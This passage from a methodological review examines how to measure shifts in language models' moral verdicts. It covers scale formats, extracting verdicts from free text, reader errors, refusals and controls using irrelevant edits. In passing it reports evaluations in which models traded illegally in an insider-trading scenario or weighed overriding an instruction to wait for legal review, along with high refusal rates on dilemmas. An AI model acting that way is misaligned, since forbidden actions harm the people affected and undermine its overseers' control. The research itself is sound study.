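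### The case against scales

Ratings can saturate too, since a course of action already rated 98 out of 100 has little room to rise. They can also bunch at certain values. If a model uses only multiples of ten, a small change in stance may leave the rating at 80, which hides the shift, or move it to 90, which exaggerates it.

*Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) asked models to rate wrongdoing from 0 to 4 and, where possible, averaged the three likeliest ratings, weighted by their probabilities. This average can show shifts that the likeliest rating alone hides. Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 10, 60 and 30 per cent to ratings of 1, 2 and 3, and an added fact changes them to 5, 50 and 45 per cent. The likeliest rating is 2 both times, but the weighted average rises from 2.2 to 2.4. In the study's sample, only xAI's models and OpenAI's non-reasoning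 models allowed this calculation. With other models, investigators have to average over repeated runs.

Models may also avoid the ends of a scale. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026), a study of clinical scoring, cites several earlier findings that model raters squeeze their scores towards the middle, which would shrink shifts in the clearest cases. Huang's dilemmas show less sign of this, since each model's stances covered between 1.35 and 1.98 of the 2 available units. But the differences in range make models hard to compare. Haiku 4.5 with reasoning ran from −0.80 to 0.55, while Gemini 3 Flash used almost the whole scale. Haiku may hold milder stances, or it may express equally strong ones with milder numbers. Ratings alone can't distinguish these possibilities, and Huang accepts that the units are not shared across models. A shift of 0.20 in one model and 0.30 in another therefore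 doesn't show that the second is more sensitive.

The evidence on scale length is mixed. In Huang's data, the choice between 0–10 and 0–100 explained only 2 or 3 per cent of the variation between forms, while the direction of the scale explained about 20 per cent and the wording explained 45 per cent. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared model and human scores on six benchmarks and found the best agreement on a 0–5 scale and the worst on 0–10. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten models rate the sentiment and toxicity of sentences and found that finer scales did slightly better than coarse ones.

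They found a much bigger problem with scales centred on zero. Changing the scale alone moved average toxicity scores by up to 0.93 points on a range of 1 to 7, mostly because of a scale from −3 to 3. A model may rate a harmless sentence 0 to mean "neutral", but 0 converts to 4 on the 1-to-7 scale, where the correct score is 1. Huang's centred scales changed the stance by an average of 0.06 or less, perhaps because subtraction removes any inflation that affects both courses. The scale can also change how models rank. Vaugrante and Hagendorff report that Haiku 4.5 ranked in the top three for sentiment on seven-point scales but between eighth and tenth on 0–100.

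Some prompts encourage the shift they are meant to measure. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) showed models three versions of a situation together (the original, one with a positive emotion and one with a negative emotion) and asked them to rate each from 1 to 7. The prompt told them to consider "how much the moral acceptability changes with emotions added". A model could give different ratings simply because the prompt implies that they should differ. Presenting each version in a separate run avoids this problem.

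### Direct comparisons

Lu, Zhang and Wang (2025), in *Systematic Bias in Large Language Models*, gave five models 210 statements about values, such as "Abortion should be a legal option". The models played survey respondents with assigned backgrounds and answered on a scale from 0 to 10 or with yes or no. When ratings above the midpoint counted as support, the models supported the statements 74.5 per cent of the time, compared with 60.7 per cent when they answered yes or no. Replacing the words with 1 for support and 0 for opposition gave 65.7 per cent, and swapping the digits gave 58.7 per cent, so a bias against the word "yes" can't fully explain the lower support.

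A respondent could produce this gap without being inconsistent. The researchers chose the midpoint as the dividing line, but a respondent might say "yes" only from 7 upwards. For that respondent, a move from 5 to 6.5 would show in the ratings but not in the yes-or-no answers. In a second experiment, on the sentiment of news headlines, Lu and colleagues could compare both formats with human ratings. The yes-or-no answers were too negative on average, while the scaled answers showed no significant bias. This result favours scales, but it concerns sentiment rather than moral verdicts.

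*Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) also favours scoring texts separately over choosing between them. Irrelevant features flipped about 35 per cent of a model's choices but only 9 per cent of its judgments based on separate scores. Since flips are most common near a tie, part of the gap may come from forcing a choice between texts of similar quality.

*Moral Lenses, Political Coordinates* (2026) uses agree-or-disagree answers for its moral questionnaires rather than graded ones. It argues that models use the intermediate points of a scale inconsistently and may settle on the middle without engaging with the question. Both concerns are reasonable, but the study only needed to know which side a model was on. Agree-or-disagree answers saturate, so they can hide shifts that don't move a model to the other side.

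Findings in the wider literature also conflict, according to the review in *GYROval*, a benchmark of cultural values (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026). Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that forced survey answers became close to random after correction for order and labels, whereas Moore and colleagues found models fairly consistent between multiple-choice and open questions. The strongest evidence against ratings comes from Meyer and colleagues, who gave 56 models 29 psychological questionnaires. Such questionnaires reverse some items, so a person who agrees with one statement should disagree with its opposite. People's scores on the two kinds of item correlated negatively (−0.69 to −0.82), but the models' scores correlated positively (0.61 to 0.81), which means that models tended to agree with both or disagree with both.

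Huang's measure handles this better than a single rating because it takes the difference between the ratings for both courses. Suppose the hardship sentence raises both of the billing model's ratings by 0.10. Asking only about telling would show a shift of 0.10, while the difference would correctly show none. Forced choices don't avoid the problem. Didenko and colleagues used them in their own benchmark, with the options in a fixed order. The answer that raises a model's score came second in 129 of the 141 items where they could identify it, an imbalance like the one in Takemoto's scenarios.

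None of these studies added a moral consideration and compared the resulting shifts between yes-or-no and graded answers. Using different formats for different dilemmas can't replace that comparison. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* used yes-or-no questions for its COVID-19 dilemmas and ratings from 1 to 7 for others, such as one about torture. It concluded that the models' moral leanings depend on the scenario, but some of that dependence could come from the answer format.

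### Using both, and testing one against the other

Yes-or-no questions suit claims about systems that output a yes or a no, and cases near a tie, where the verdict rate can rise or fall substantially. Ratings require extra assumptions, but they are worth using when pilot runs put the verdict rate above about 90 per cent or below 10. Reporting both takes little extra work and makes each easier to interpret. If hardship raises *θ* while the verdict rate stays at 99 per cent, it has probably strengthened a leaning without changing the advice that managers get. If the verdict rate moves from 50 to 65 per cent and neither rating changes, it is more likely that response bias has changed, which flip pairs can check.

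Researchers can test whether ratings reveal real shifts that verdicts hide. They would first take a version of the billing case where the model says "tell" in 99 per cent of runs, and measure how much adding the hardship sentence raises *θ*. They would then add a strong reason against telling to the versions with and without hardship, for example that the repayment would bankrupt the firm and put forty people out of work. They would adjust the strength of that reason until the model says "tell" in about 50 per cent of runs without the hardship sentence, which leaves room for the rate to rise. If hardship has a real effect of 1 log-odds unit, adding it should raise the rate to about 73 per cent, a change that about 66 runs per version would usually detect.

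The investigator would repeat this over many cases and considerations. If the rating shifts measured under saturation predicted the verdict shifts measured near 50 per cent, the graded answers would be detecting shifts that yes-or-no answers had missed. If the ratings moved but the verdicts did not change even near 50 per cent, the sceptics would be right that the ratings mostly reflect how the model uses numbers. A failed prediction in a few cases would prove little, because hardship may carry a different weight when forty jobs are at stake.

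## Can a verdict be read reliably from free text?

A program can count ratings and forced choices directly. But a manager who describes the overcharge to a chat assistant gets several paragraphs, which may praise honesty, suggest a call to the lawyers and end with "you might consider raising this with the client". Before an investigator can calculate a verdict rate, a person or a program has to decide whether that reply means "tell", a step called *answer extraction*.

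The protocol view favours free text because it is the format most users see. But sorting the replies by verdict adds errors, and some replies contain no verdict.

### Patterns and first tokens

Pattern matching, the method that takes the least computation, searches each reply for a fixed string such as "yes" or "(A)". It works well when the model keeps to the expected format but can fail abruptly when it doesn't. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports how often pattern matching found no answer on six multiple-choice tests of knowledge and reasoning. Across these tests, the failure rate was at most 4 per cent for the largest Gemma 3 model, 5 to 47 per cent for a small Llama 3 model, and 66 to 99 per cent for one model with 1.7 billion parameters.

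Unread answers do more harm when they are not a random sample, which is often the case. Huang's program failed to read 2,400 yes-or-no answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6 at maximum reasoning effort. In all but one of them, the model had answered but had put a full stop inside the bold markers. The program read 78 per cent of the answers when the question said "approve" and listed "yes" first, and 44 per cent when it said "oppose" and listed "no" first. It also read 75 per cent of the answers on dilemmas where the model leaned clearly one way, and 54 per cent on closer ones. Dropping the unread answers would therefore remove a larger share of the close cases, where shifts are easiest to detect. Recovering them moved the model's apparent bias from −0.18 to −0.13.

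A program can also extract the wrong string as the answer. *Finding Answers in Thought Matters* (2025) applied several extraction rules to the same output from a reasoning model. One rule took an answer from the middle of the reasoning instead of the final one, and another mistook the "C" of a unit of measurement for option C. Similarly, a program could take the first word of a reply to the billing case that begins "Yes, honesty matters, but" as the verdict.

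Another method uses only the probabilities of the reply's first token. Suppose the billing model starts with "Yes" with probability 0.02, with "No" with probability 0.01, and otherwise with a word such as "This" or "I". Comparing "Yes" with "No" gives a verdict rate of 67 per cent, but that rate covers only 3 replies in 100. The other 97 could recommend telling much more often or much less often.

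This mismatch was large in some early chat models. *My Answer is C* (2024) found that first-token probabilities heavily misrepresented the written answers, and described the method as least reliable on sensitive topics, where models often refuse. In *Look at the Text* (2024), one version of Google's Gemma scored 30.2 on a knowledge test when graded by its first tokens and 50.8 when graded by its written answers, while a Mistral model scored about 53 both ways. These were small models, and the mismatch may be less pronounced in later ones.

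*Survey Response Generation* (2025) tried two fixes. One restricts the model to tokens that stand for a listed option, and the other starts the reply with a fixed phrase such as "My answer is" and reads the next token. Both come close to forcing a choice, so they can't show whether the model would have given a verdict if left to answer freely.

### Model readers and human coders

A second language model can read the whole reply and sort it into categories, sometimes with very few errors. In 2024, Röttger and colleagues used GPT-4 to decide whether open-ended replies agreed with a political proposition, disagreed or did neither. On 200 replies that two of the researchers had also labelled, GPT-4 was right 99 per cent of the time for one model's replies and 100 per cent for the other's.

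But readers have response biases too. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Wording Steers the Evaluation*, asked 14 models opposite questions about the same texts, such as "Is this response toxic?" and "Is this response non-toxic?". Even the most consistent model, GPT-5-mini, contradicted itself on 5.7 per cent of items on average, and some small models did so on more than half. The Llama models tended to agree with whatever the question proposed, and OpenAI's models tended to reject it. Deciding whether a text is toxic is harder than reporting what a reply recommends, so these rates probably overstate the problem for verdicts. Still, an investigator can easily check for it by asking the reader whether each reply recommends telling, asking separately whether it recommends keeping quiet, and looking for contradictions.

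Human coding is the usual standard for judging a reader, although people disagree as well. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva had two people sort 100 free-text replies about Reddit conflicts into five categories: the narrator is at fault, the other party is, both are, neither is, or the reply gives no verdict. The coders agreed on 66.1 per cent of replies. Some of that agreement would occur by luck, so researchers often report Cohen's kappa,

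κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement),

which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Here κ was 0.57, which implies a chance agreement of about 21 per cent. When only two categories remained, according to whether the reply blamed the narrator at all, the coders agreed on 88.7 per cent and κ rose to 0.76. Much of the disagreement concerned whether the narrator alone was at fault or both parties were, and whether a gentle reply cleared everyone or gave no verdict. No model reader can match both coders on replies that the coders themselves read differently.

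### What reading errors do to a shift

Let *p* be the true rate of "tell" among replies that contain a verdict. Suppose the reader correctly classifies a share *a* of the "tell" replies and a share *c* of the "don't tell" replies. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the standard formula for what the investigator will record:

recorded rate = *ap* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *p*) = (*a* + *c* − 1)*p* + (1 − *c*).

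If *a* and *c* stay the same when the investigator adds a consideration, the last term cancels in the subtraction. The recorded shift is then the true shift multiplied by *a* + *c* − 1. For a reader that is 90 per cent accurate on both verdicts, the recorded shift is 0.8 times the true shift. If the accuracies change with the added text, the last term no longer cancels.

| Billing case | True rate of "tell" | "Tell" replies read correctly | "Don't tell" replies read correctly | Recorded rate |
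|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Steady reader* | | | | |
| Without hardship | 60% | 90% | 90% | 58% |
| With hardship | 75% | 90% | 90% | 70% |
| *Errors that create a shift* | | | | |
| Without hardship | 50% | 90% | 90% | 50% |
| With hardship | 50% | 95% | 75% | 60% |
| *Errors that hide a shift* | | | | |
| Without hardship | 50% | 90% | 90% | 50% |
| With hardship | 65% | 75% | 95% | 50.5% |

With the steady reader, the 15-point shift becomes 12 points, so detecting it with 80 per cent power takes about 250 runs per version instead of 150.

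In the middle pair, the hardship sentence has no effect on the model's verdicts, yet the investigator records a 10-point shift. This could easily happen, because replies to the hardship version may spend two paragraphs sympathising with the client before concluding that the manager has no duty to speak up, and a reader may mistake the sympathy for a recommendation to tell. The last pair has the opposite error, which hides almost all of a real 15-point shift, and more runs would not correct either result.

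Investigators can try to undo the errors. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) solves the formula for the true rate,

*p* = (recorded rate + *c* − 1)/(*a* + *c* − 1),

and estimates *a* and *c* from a sample that people have labelled. For the steady reader, this restores the shift from 12 points to 15. It doesn't restore the lost precision, because it divides the noise by 0.8 as well. With 100 runs per version, the standard error of the corrected shift is 8.4 points, compared with 6.5 for a perfect reader, even before allowing for uncertainty about *a* and *c*. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when *a* + *c* − 1 is small. A reader that is right 60 per cent of the time on both verdicts would require the investigator to multiply the recorded shift, and its noise, by five.

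The correction also assumes that the labelled sample has the same error rates as the replies under study. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of peer-review comments made similar points. In a labelled sample of 164 pairs, it was right on 87.1 per cent of the similar pairs and 96.8 per cent of the others. The sample contained no pairs in which people had written both comments, so the researchers had to assume that the same accuracies applied to those pairs. They call this "a plausible but untested assumption".

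If that assumption is false, the correction can increase the error. Suppose the investigator labels only replies to the first billing version, finds 90 per cent accuracy on both verdicts, and applies those figures to the middle pair in the table. The corrected rate for the hardship version is (0.60 − 0.10)/0.80 = 62.5 per cent, so the false shift grows from 10 points to 12.5. The correct accuracies for that version, 95 and 75 per cent, give the true rate of 50 per cent. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) gives a similar warning about online content, where the most-viewed posts may also be the hardest to label.

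People therefore need to label replies from both versions. Estimating an accuracy of about 90 per cent to within 5 points takes around 140 labelled replies for each verdict in each version, or more than 550 in all. An experiment with 100 runs per version produces only 200 replies, so it is simpler for people to read every one. A model reader is worth using when an experiment has many cases and thousands of replies. The people labelling should not know which version a reply answers. A mention of the client's hardship can reveal the version, but someone can blank out those phrases before labelling starts.

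### Refusals and non-answers

Some replies contain no verdict, however well they are read, and many studies drop them. Himmelreich's experiments with the trolley problem show that this can mislead. The original prompt asked "Should I pull the lever?" and demanded a yes or a no. In the session of 14 March described earlier, GPT-4o answered "yes" in 14 of 100 runs and "no" in only 17. The other 69 runs gave no verdict: 21 were refusals, and 48 discussed the problem without a clear answer.

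The model usually doesn't answer this question. If the investigator drops the non-answers, 14 "yes" and 17 "no" become a "yes" rate of 14/31, or 45 per cent, and the model looks nearly evenly divided about the trolley problem. When Himmelreich instead asked whether it was "morally permissible" to pull the lever, the same model answered "yes" 99 per cent of the time.

Himmelreich concludes that the refusals and indecision masked a disposition to save the greater number. The permissibility question alone is weak evidence for this, because a person can think an act permissible and still decline to advise someone to do it. GPT-4o-mini's answers differed in this way in the footbridge dilemma, where saving five people means pushing one to their death. It called pushing permissible 92 per cent of the time but recommended it at most 7 per cent of the time. A third prompt supports Himmelreich's conclusion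 better. It kept "Should I pull the lever?" but described the scenario instead of naming the trolley problem, and GPT-4o answered "yes" every time.

Dropping non-answers can also create a shift between two prompts. On the footbridge dilemma, OpenAI's o3-mini answered "yes" in 2 per cent of runs, "no" in 12 per cent and refused in 86 per cent. When the prompt offered "No or Yes" instead of "Yes or No", the figures were 2, 46 and 52 per cent. Among clear answers, the share of "yes" fell from 14 per cent to 4 because some refusals became "no", while "yes" stayed at 2 per cent of all runs.

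An added moral consideration could do the same. Here are invented counts for the billing case, with 100 runs of each version.

| | Tell | Don't tell | No verdict | "Tell" as a share of verdicts | "Tell" as a share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without hardship | 45 | 30 | 25 | 60% | 45% |
| With hardship | 45 | 15 | 40 | 75% | 45% |

Hardship makes the model recommend silence less often, which is a real response to a moral reason, but the model recommends telling exactly as often as before. An investigator who drops the non-answers will report the familiar shift from 60 to 75 per cent and wrongly conclude that hardship makes the model recommend telling more often.

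The counts don't show what the model would have answered if it had given a verdict every time. If every non-answer would have been "tell" in the first version and "don't tell" in the second, the shift would be −25 points, and with the reverse pattern it would be +40. It is best to treat "no verdict" as a third outcome, compare all three shares across versions, and report refusals separately from replies that discuss the case without deciding it. Separating those two requires a written rule, because GPT-4o sometimes opened with "I'm sorry" and then discussed the dilemma at length. Himmelreich counted such replies as unclear answers, but a program that searches for apologies would count them as refusals.

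### Does free text give the same verdict as a forced choice?

Free text doesn't always contain a verdict. The classic evidence comes from Röttger and colleagues, who gave ten models the 62 propositions of the Political Compass Test, an online political questionnaire. When the prompt listed the options but didn't insist on a choice, all ten models often failed to choose one, and four never chose one. In a sample of 100 of these invalid answers, 63 argued both sides and only 6 were refusals.

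They then asked GPT-3.5 and a Mistral model to write an opinion piece or a blog post taking a clear stance. On 19 propositions for GPT-3.5 and 23 for Mistral, the model mostly agreed when it chose from the list but mostly disagreed in its own writing, and no proposition showed the reverse. The reader made almost no errors, so extraction errors can't explain this pattern. Its consistent direction suggests that the list of options made the models more likely to agree. Both models date from 2023, so the result is now mainly a reason to check newer ones.

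In *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, Nair and Wang (2025) compared models' short and long answers to 1,360 everyday dilemmas. They inferred one ranking of each model's values from the actions it chose in the short answers, and another from the order of its arguments in the long ones. The two rankings correlated only weakly in five families of small models. Some of the mismatch may come from the method of inferring values, because a model can choose honesty over privacy and still discuss privacy first, even though the prompt told it to start with the values it preferred. The long-answer rankings also changed with the number of arguments the model had to write, which suggests that argument order is an unstable measure.

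Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found a large gap between protocols in more recent models. They gave four models 1,200 texts, some original Reddit posts and the rest edited versions, under several protocols. The models blamed the narrator alone in 38.2 per cent of cases when the prompt demanded one of five labels and then an explanation, but in 9.2 per cent when the prompt contained only the story. In the story-only condition, the model that read the replies classified 21 per cent of those to original posts as containing no verdict.

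That reader made many mistakes. On 59 replies also coded by two people, its agreement with them on the five categories was only κ = 0.36 and 0.47. It found no verdict in 40 per cent of these replies, while the coders found none in 15 to 19 per cent. It was also instructed to put the judgment of actions before sympathy for feelings, but only for posts rewritten from another point of view. Different instructions could produce different error rates, so comparing the rewritten posts with the others risks the false shift in the worked example.

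It is also unclear which model read the verdicts. The paper's methods section and reliability check name GPT-4.1-mini, but two of its tables name Google's Gemini. If Gemini produced the results, the reliability figures are for a different model.

Even so, reading errors probably don't explain most of the gap. If all of the 21 per cent without a verdict had blamed the narrator alone, the free-text figure would rise only to about 30 per cent, well below 38. The reader agreed well with the coders on the simpler question of whether a reply blamed the narrator at all, with κ between 0.79 and 0.90. By that measure, moving from labels to free text reversed the narrator's status 875 times, and 775 of those changes cleared the narrator. The gap may be smaller for ordinary posts, though, because the researchers sampled four kinds of blame verdict equally. In the full collection, more than half of the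 verdicts blamed the other party, and those verdicts changed the least.

Huang's results appear to show the opposite. Two readers from different model families both found a clear decision in 97.5 per cent of 23,035 replies, which is the commitment rate mentioned earlier. They gave the same classification to 99.3 per cent of the replies that both scored. All 159 disagreements were about whether a reply committed to a decision, and the readers never assigned opposite verdicts. Reversing the order of the reader's own options changed none of 2,257 verdicts.

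A human check also showed more disagreement about whether a reply contained a decision than about the decision's direction. A single coder, who was also the paper's author, labeled 120 replies without seeing the readers' labels. The sample was selected to include many hard replies. When the coder and a reader both found a decision, they agreed on its direction in all but one case. On whether there was a decision, the coder's agreement with the readers was κ = 0.80 for one and 0.66 for the other.

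### What the two tasks asked for

Huang described two courses of action and asked the model to decide, so the reader only had to recognise which one it chose. In their free-text condition, van Nuenen and Sachdeva did not tell the model to decide anything, so a reply could comfort the narrator and suggest a conversation without saying who was at fault. The reader also had to choose among five categories, some of which differ by degree, so "you could have been kinder, but she overreacted" might mean that both people were at fault or mainly one.

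The two results are therefore compatible. Current model readers can extract a verdict very reliably when the prompt asks for a decision between two actions, but much less reliably when the answering model is free to avoid a verdict or when the verdict divides blame among several people. Huang's format removes the answer labels but still asks for a choice, so it can't show whether a model would volunteer the same verdict to a user who only describes a problem.

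In the billing case, researchers studying the model's stance should therefore ask it to decide in its own words. Researchers studying the advice managers receive should send a realistic message and expect many replies without a verdict.

### Separating the question from the labels

Why the models blamed narrators so much less in free text is still disputed. The reason may be that nobody asked them for a verdict, or that the labels drew out blame they would not otherwise express. One additional prompt would help distinguish these explanations. An investigator could give a model the same Reddit posts in three ways: alone, with a request to say in its own words who was at fault, and with the five labels. Two people would then code a sample of the free-text replies from each condition without knowing which prompt produced them.

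If asking for a verdict without supplying labels raises the share of replies that blame only the narrator from about 9 per cent to nearly 38 per cent, the models had a verdict and usually left it out. If the share stays near 9 per cent although almost every reply now gives a verdict, the labels account for most of the difference. A figure in between would show how much the request and the labels each contribute.

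A further experiment would test whether the format changes a model's sensitivity to reasons. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that the gap between labels and free text was about the same size whichever edit a story contained. This is mildly reassuring, but two formats can disagree equally often on both versions of a case and still produce different shifts, because the disagreements may be in different directions. The investigator would need to add a consideration such as hardship to many cases under all three prompts, estimate the reader's accuracy separately for each version, and compare the shifts. If the shifts matched under the two prompts that request a verdict but were smaller when the model saw only the story, the consideration would be affecting a judgment that users seldom see. If the shifts differed between the labels and the requested free-text verdicts even after correction for reading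 errors, the format would be changing how much the consideration appears to affect the verdict.

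## Which rewordings are fair controls for a moral change?

Adding the hardship sentence to the billing case changes the client's finances, but it also makes the case longer, the client more vivid and the tone sadder. Any of these side effects could change the verdict even if the model gives hardship no weight as a reason, and settling on a format and reading every reply correctly doesn't rule this out. The usual significance test can't separate these effects from the effect of hardship, because it compares the shift with zero, the shift expected if the text hadn't changed at all.

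### Comparing a consideration with irrelevant edits

A better comparison is with the shifts produced by edits of the same size and kind that have no moral content. Suppose the hardship sentence moves the rate of "tell" from 60 to 72 per cent, with 400 runs per version. Tested against zero, this 12-point shift has a p-value of about 0.0003. The investigator then writes 20 more versions, each with one irrelevant sentence about the client, who has repainted the shopfront, say, or changed the opening hours. Two of the 20 move the rate by 12 points or more. If the hardship sentence were just another irrelevant sentence, it would be equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all 21 by size of shift. The chance that it would come in the top three is

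*p* = (2 + 1)/(20 + 1) ≈ 0.14.

The first p-value shows that the added text affects the verdict, but almost any added text would show an effect with enough runs. The second is only weak evidence that hardship does more than irrelevant text would. Hardship may still matter, but the model is so sensitive to wording on this case that a 12-point effect is hard to distinguish from the effect of irrelevant text.

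With twenty irrelevant edits to one case, the p-value can never fall below 1/21, or 0.048. Adding cases is usually easier than writing hundreds of filler sentences for one. With four irrelevant edits per case, the hardship sentence should produce the largest upward shift by chance in one case out of five, or about 6 in 30. If it did so in 15 of 30 cases, the probability of that by chance would be about 2 in 10,000.

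The irrelevant sentences should be in the same place as the hardship sentence and have a similar length. They should also be about the client, because any sentence about the client may draw attention to the client's interests. Tone is harder to match, because few sentences are both sad and almost irrelevant to the debt. One example is a sentence saying that the client's football team has been relegated. The filler in *Principled Under Pressure*, described earlier, gives one irrelevant edit per scenario. That is enough to estimate the average effect of filler over many scenarios, but not how much the effect varies between different irrelevant edits to the same scenario.

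### Story edits and the noise floor

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested both irrelevant and possibly relevant edits on a large scale. They had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrite their Reddit conflicts in 11 ways, and ran each version once on each of four models. Three were surface edits that removed a background sentence, changed a trivial detail or added an irrelevant sentence. Two were meant to change the point of view. Six added a persuasion cue, such as the narrator's guilt or the opinion of friends. They counted a verdict as a flip if it differed from the majority verdict in three runs on the original story.

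The "noise floor" in the table is the share of unchanged stories on which three runs did not all agree. The next column is the flip rate expected if an edit had no effect, calculated from the noise floor.

| Model | Noise floor | Flips expected by chance | Surface edits | Point of view | Persuasion cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 1.3–2.6% | 7.3% | 17.2% | 12.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 2.1–4.1% | 7.1% | 22.8% | 10.7% |
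| Qwen2.5 72B | 9.8% | 3.3–6.5% | 7.6% | 30.2% | 10.0% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 4.5–8.9% | 8.2% | 27.0% | 10.6% |
| All four | 8.3% | 2.8–5.5% | 7.5% | 24.3% | 10.8% |

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that surface edits stay largely within the noise floor. But by the formulas for unchanged cases, when an edit has no effect, a new run should differ from the majority only a third to two thirds as often as three runs disagree among themselves. Chance therefore accounts for 2.8 to 5.5 of the 7.5 points, and the edits account for the other 2.0 to 4.7. These ranges are approximate because the formulas assume two possible verdicts and this study had five.

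Only DeepSeek V3's surface flips fall within the range expected by chance. GPT-4.1 flipped almost three times as often as the top of its range. The surface flip rates are nearly the same for all four models, although DeepSeek V3's noise floor is more than three times GPT-4.1's. If most of these flips were noise, DeepSeek V3 should have had far more than GPT-4.1.

Some of the excess may be legitimate. One surface edit removed a sentence giving the narrator's height, age and weight from a post about body image, and at least three of the four models changed their verdict. Gemini was told to remove only inessential background, but the narrator's weight could easily matter in that story.

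In the same data, adding an irrelevant sentence flipped 8.1 per cent of verdicts. Adding a sentence in which most people say the narrator overreacted flipped 11.6 per cent, and adding an admission that the narrator had behaved this way before flipped 12.1 per cent. By this roughly matched comparison, the content of the two cues accounts for only 3.5 to 4 percentage points of these rates. The direction of the flips is better evidence that content matters. Surface edits flipped verdicts both ways about equally, while the disapproval of others moved verdicts 4.3 percentage points towards blaming the narrator.

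### A new point of view or a new question?

The 24.3 per cent figure for point of view is far above what chance could produce, and van Nuenen and Sachdeva take it as evidence that models treat narrative perspective as morally informative. Their design can't establish this, because the question changed along with the story. For the original posts, the prompt asked whether the poster was "the asshole" and listed the forum's labels. For the edited posts, it used labels such as "At_Fault" and "No_One_At_Fault". The paper's methods section describes the instructions as identical, but the prompts in its appendix differ.

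One of the two edits, the "first-person" version, hardly changes the point of view, because posts on the forum are normally in the first person already. It mainly removes references to Reddit and replaces the closing question with "Am I at fault?". It still flipped 21.3 per cent of verdicts, compared with 27.3 per cent for the third-person version, so most of the effect appeared without a change of narrator. Being at fault also differs from being an asshole, since a considerate person can make a blameworthy mistake.

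Changing the instructions can produce flips on this scale. When the prompt asked for the explanation before the verdict, 22.8 per cent of verdicts on unedited stories changed, although that sample contained more close cases than the full collection. To separate the effect of the labels from that of the rewriting, an investigator could test both the original and third-person stories with each of the two sets of labels. The difference between the two versions under the same labels would be the effect of the rewriting.

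### Paraphrases crossed with stakes

Libert and colleagues crossed wording with a morally relevant change. Each of their three scenarios had five complete paraphrases and five levels of stakes, and they ran each of the 25 combinations 100 times on nine models. In one scenario, a monitoring agent detects a leak at an industrial site but has been told to wait for legal review. The stakes rise from a contained breach to the poisoning of a wildlife reserve and a nearby school.

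Eight of the nine models had at least one combination of scenario and stakes where the highest and lowest verdict rates among the five paraphrases differed by more than 50 points. The largest gap was 99 points, for Claude Sonnet 4.6. These gaps are the largest of 15 comparisons per model, so they overstate the typical effect, but they are far too large to come from sampling noise alone. If a model had a steady rate of 50 per cent, the rates from five samples of 100 runs would usually span about 12 points.

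Their *stability* measure uses all five rates and subtracts the variation that sampling alone would produce. Let *pⱼₖ* be the verdict rate at stakes level *j* under paraphrase *k*, *p̄ⱼ* the average over the *K* paraphrases, and *n* the number of runs per combination. Then

*sⱼ*² = Σₖ (*pⱼₖ* − *p̄ⱼ*)²/(*K* − 1),

*Bⱼ* = *sⱼ*² − *p̄ⱼ*(1 − *p̄ⱼ*)/*n*, or 0 if that is negative,

*S* = 1 − √(average of *Bⱼ* over the levels/0.30).

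The 0.30 is the highest value *sⱼ*² can reach with five paraphrases, which happens when two give a rate of 0 per cent and three give 100 per cent. Suppose five paraphrases of the billing case give rates of 50, 55, 60, 65 and 70 per cent. Then *s*² is 0.00625, and sampling accounts for 0.6 × 0.4/100 = 0.0024 of it. The remaining 0.00385 corresponds to a standard deviation of 6.2 points between wordings, and *S* is 0.89. The score can therefore look close to perfect even when wording effects are large enough to distort a 12-point shift.

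The *monotonicity* measure, *M*, tests whether verdicts move consistently in one direction as the stakes rise. Let *T* be the total movement from level to level and *N* the net movement from the first level to the last. Suppose the rates of "tell" at five increasing levels of overcharge are 30, 50, 70, 90 and 70 per cent. Then *T* is 80 points and *N* is 40. Libert and colleagues subtract the reversals expected from sampling, about 6 points here, from *T* and divide *N* by the result, so *M* = 40/(80 − 6) ≈ 0.54. A steady rise would score 1.

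This tests warranted change only in a limited sense, because it penalises a model for reversing direction but not for failing to respond. A model that ignored the overcharge would also score 1. It would get full marks for stability too, and for decisiveness if its verdict never varied. Libert and colleagues acknowledge that a model can raise these scores most easily by holding a firm preference, and that optimising for them could encourage rigid rule-following. A study of sensitivity to reasons should therefore report *N* as well as *M*. In the upselling scenario, reporting both would distinguish Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose verdicts changed strongly with the price, from Llama 3.3 and Mistral Large, whose verdicts hardly changed.

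In a further experiment, Libert and colleagues changed one kind of surface feature at a time in the insider-trading scenario. They measured the effects with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one. Among the four models that ever traded illegally, the effect was 0.11 to 0.16 for changing a name such as the manager's or the stock's, 0.20 to 0.25 for changing the company's name or the formatting, and above 0.53 for rewording the sentences. Effects tended to grow with the amount of text changed, so comparing a new twelve-word sentence with a one-word change of name would make the sentence look more important than it is.

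### Is "even if" the same as "should"?

In *Syntactic Framing Fragility*, Elkins and Chun (2026) tested rewordings they regard as logically equivalent. They gave 23 models 14 dilemmas, each followed by a proposal in one of four forms, and asked whether the model agreed or disagreed. In one dilemma, a repairman can't afford surgery that may prevent a daughter's permanent disability, and could easily rob a store. The table shows the share of answers that Elkins and Chun count as endorsing the action, averaged over the dilemmas.

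| Form, with the robbery as the example | Counts as endorsing | Chinese commercial models | US commercial models | Small open models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They should rob the store | Agree | 31% | 25% | 29% |
| They should not rob the store | Disagree | 27% | 40% | 80% |
| They should save their daughter even if it means robbing the store | Agree | 34% | 34% | 46% |
| They should not save their daughter if it means robbing the store | Disagree | 49% | 61% | 97% |

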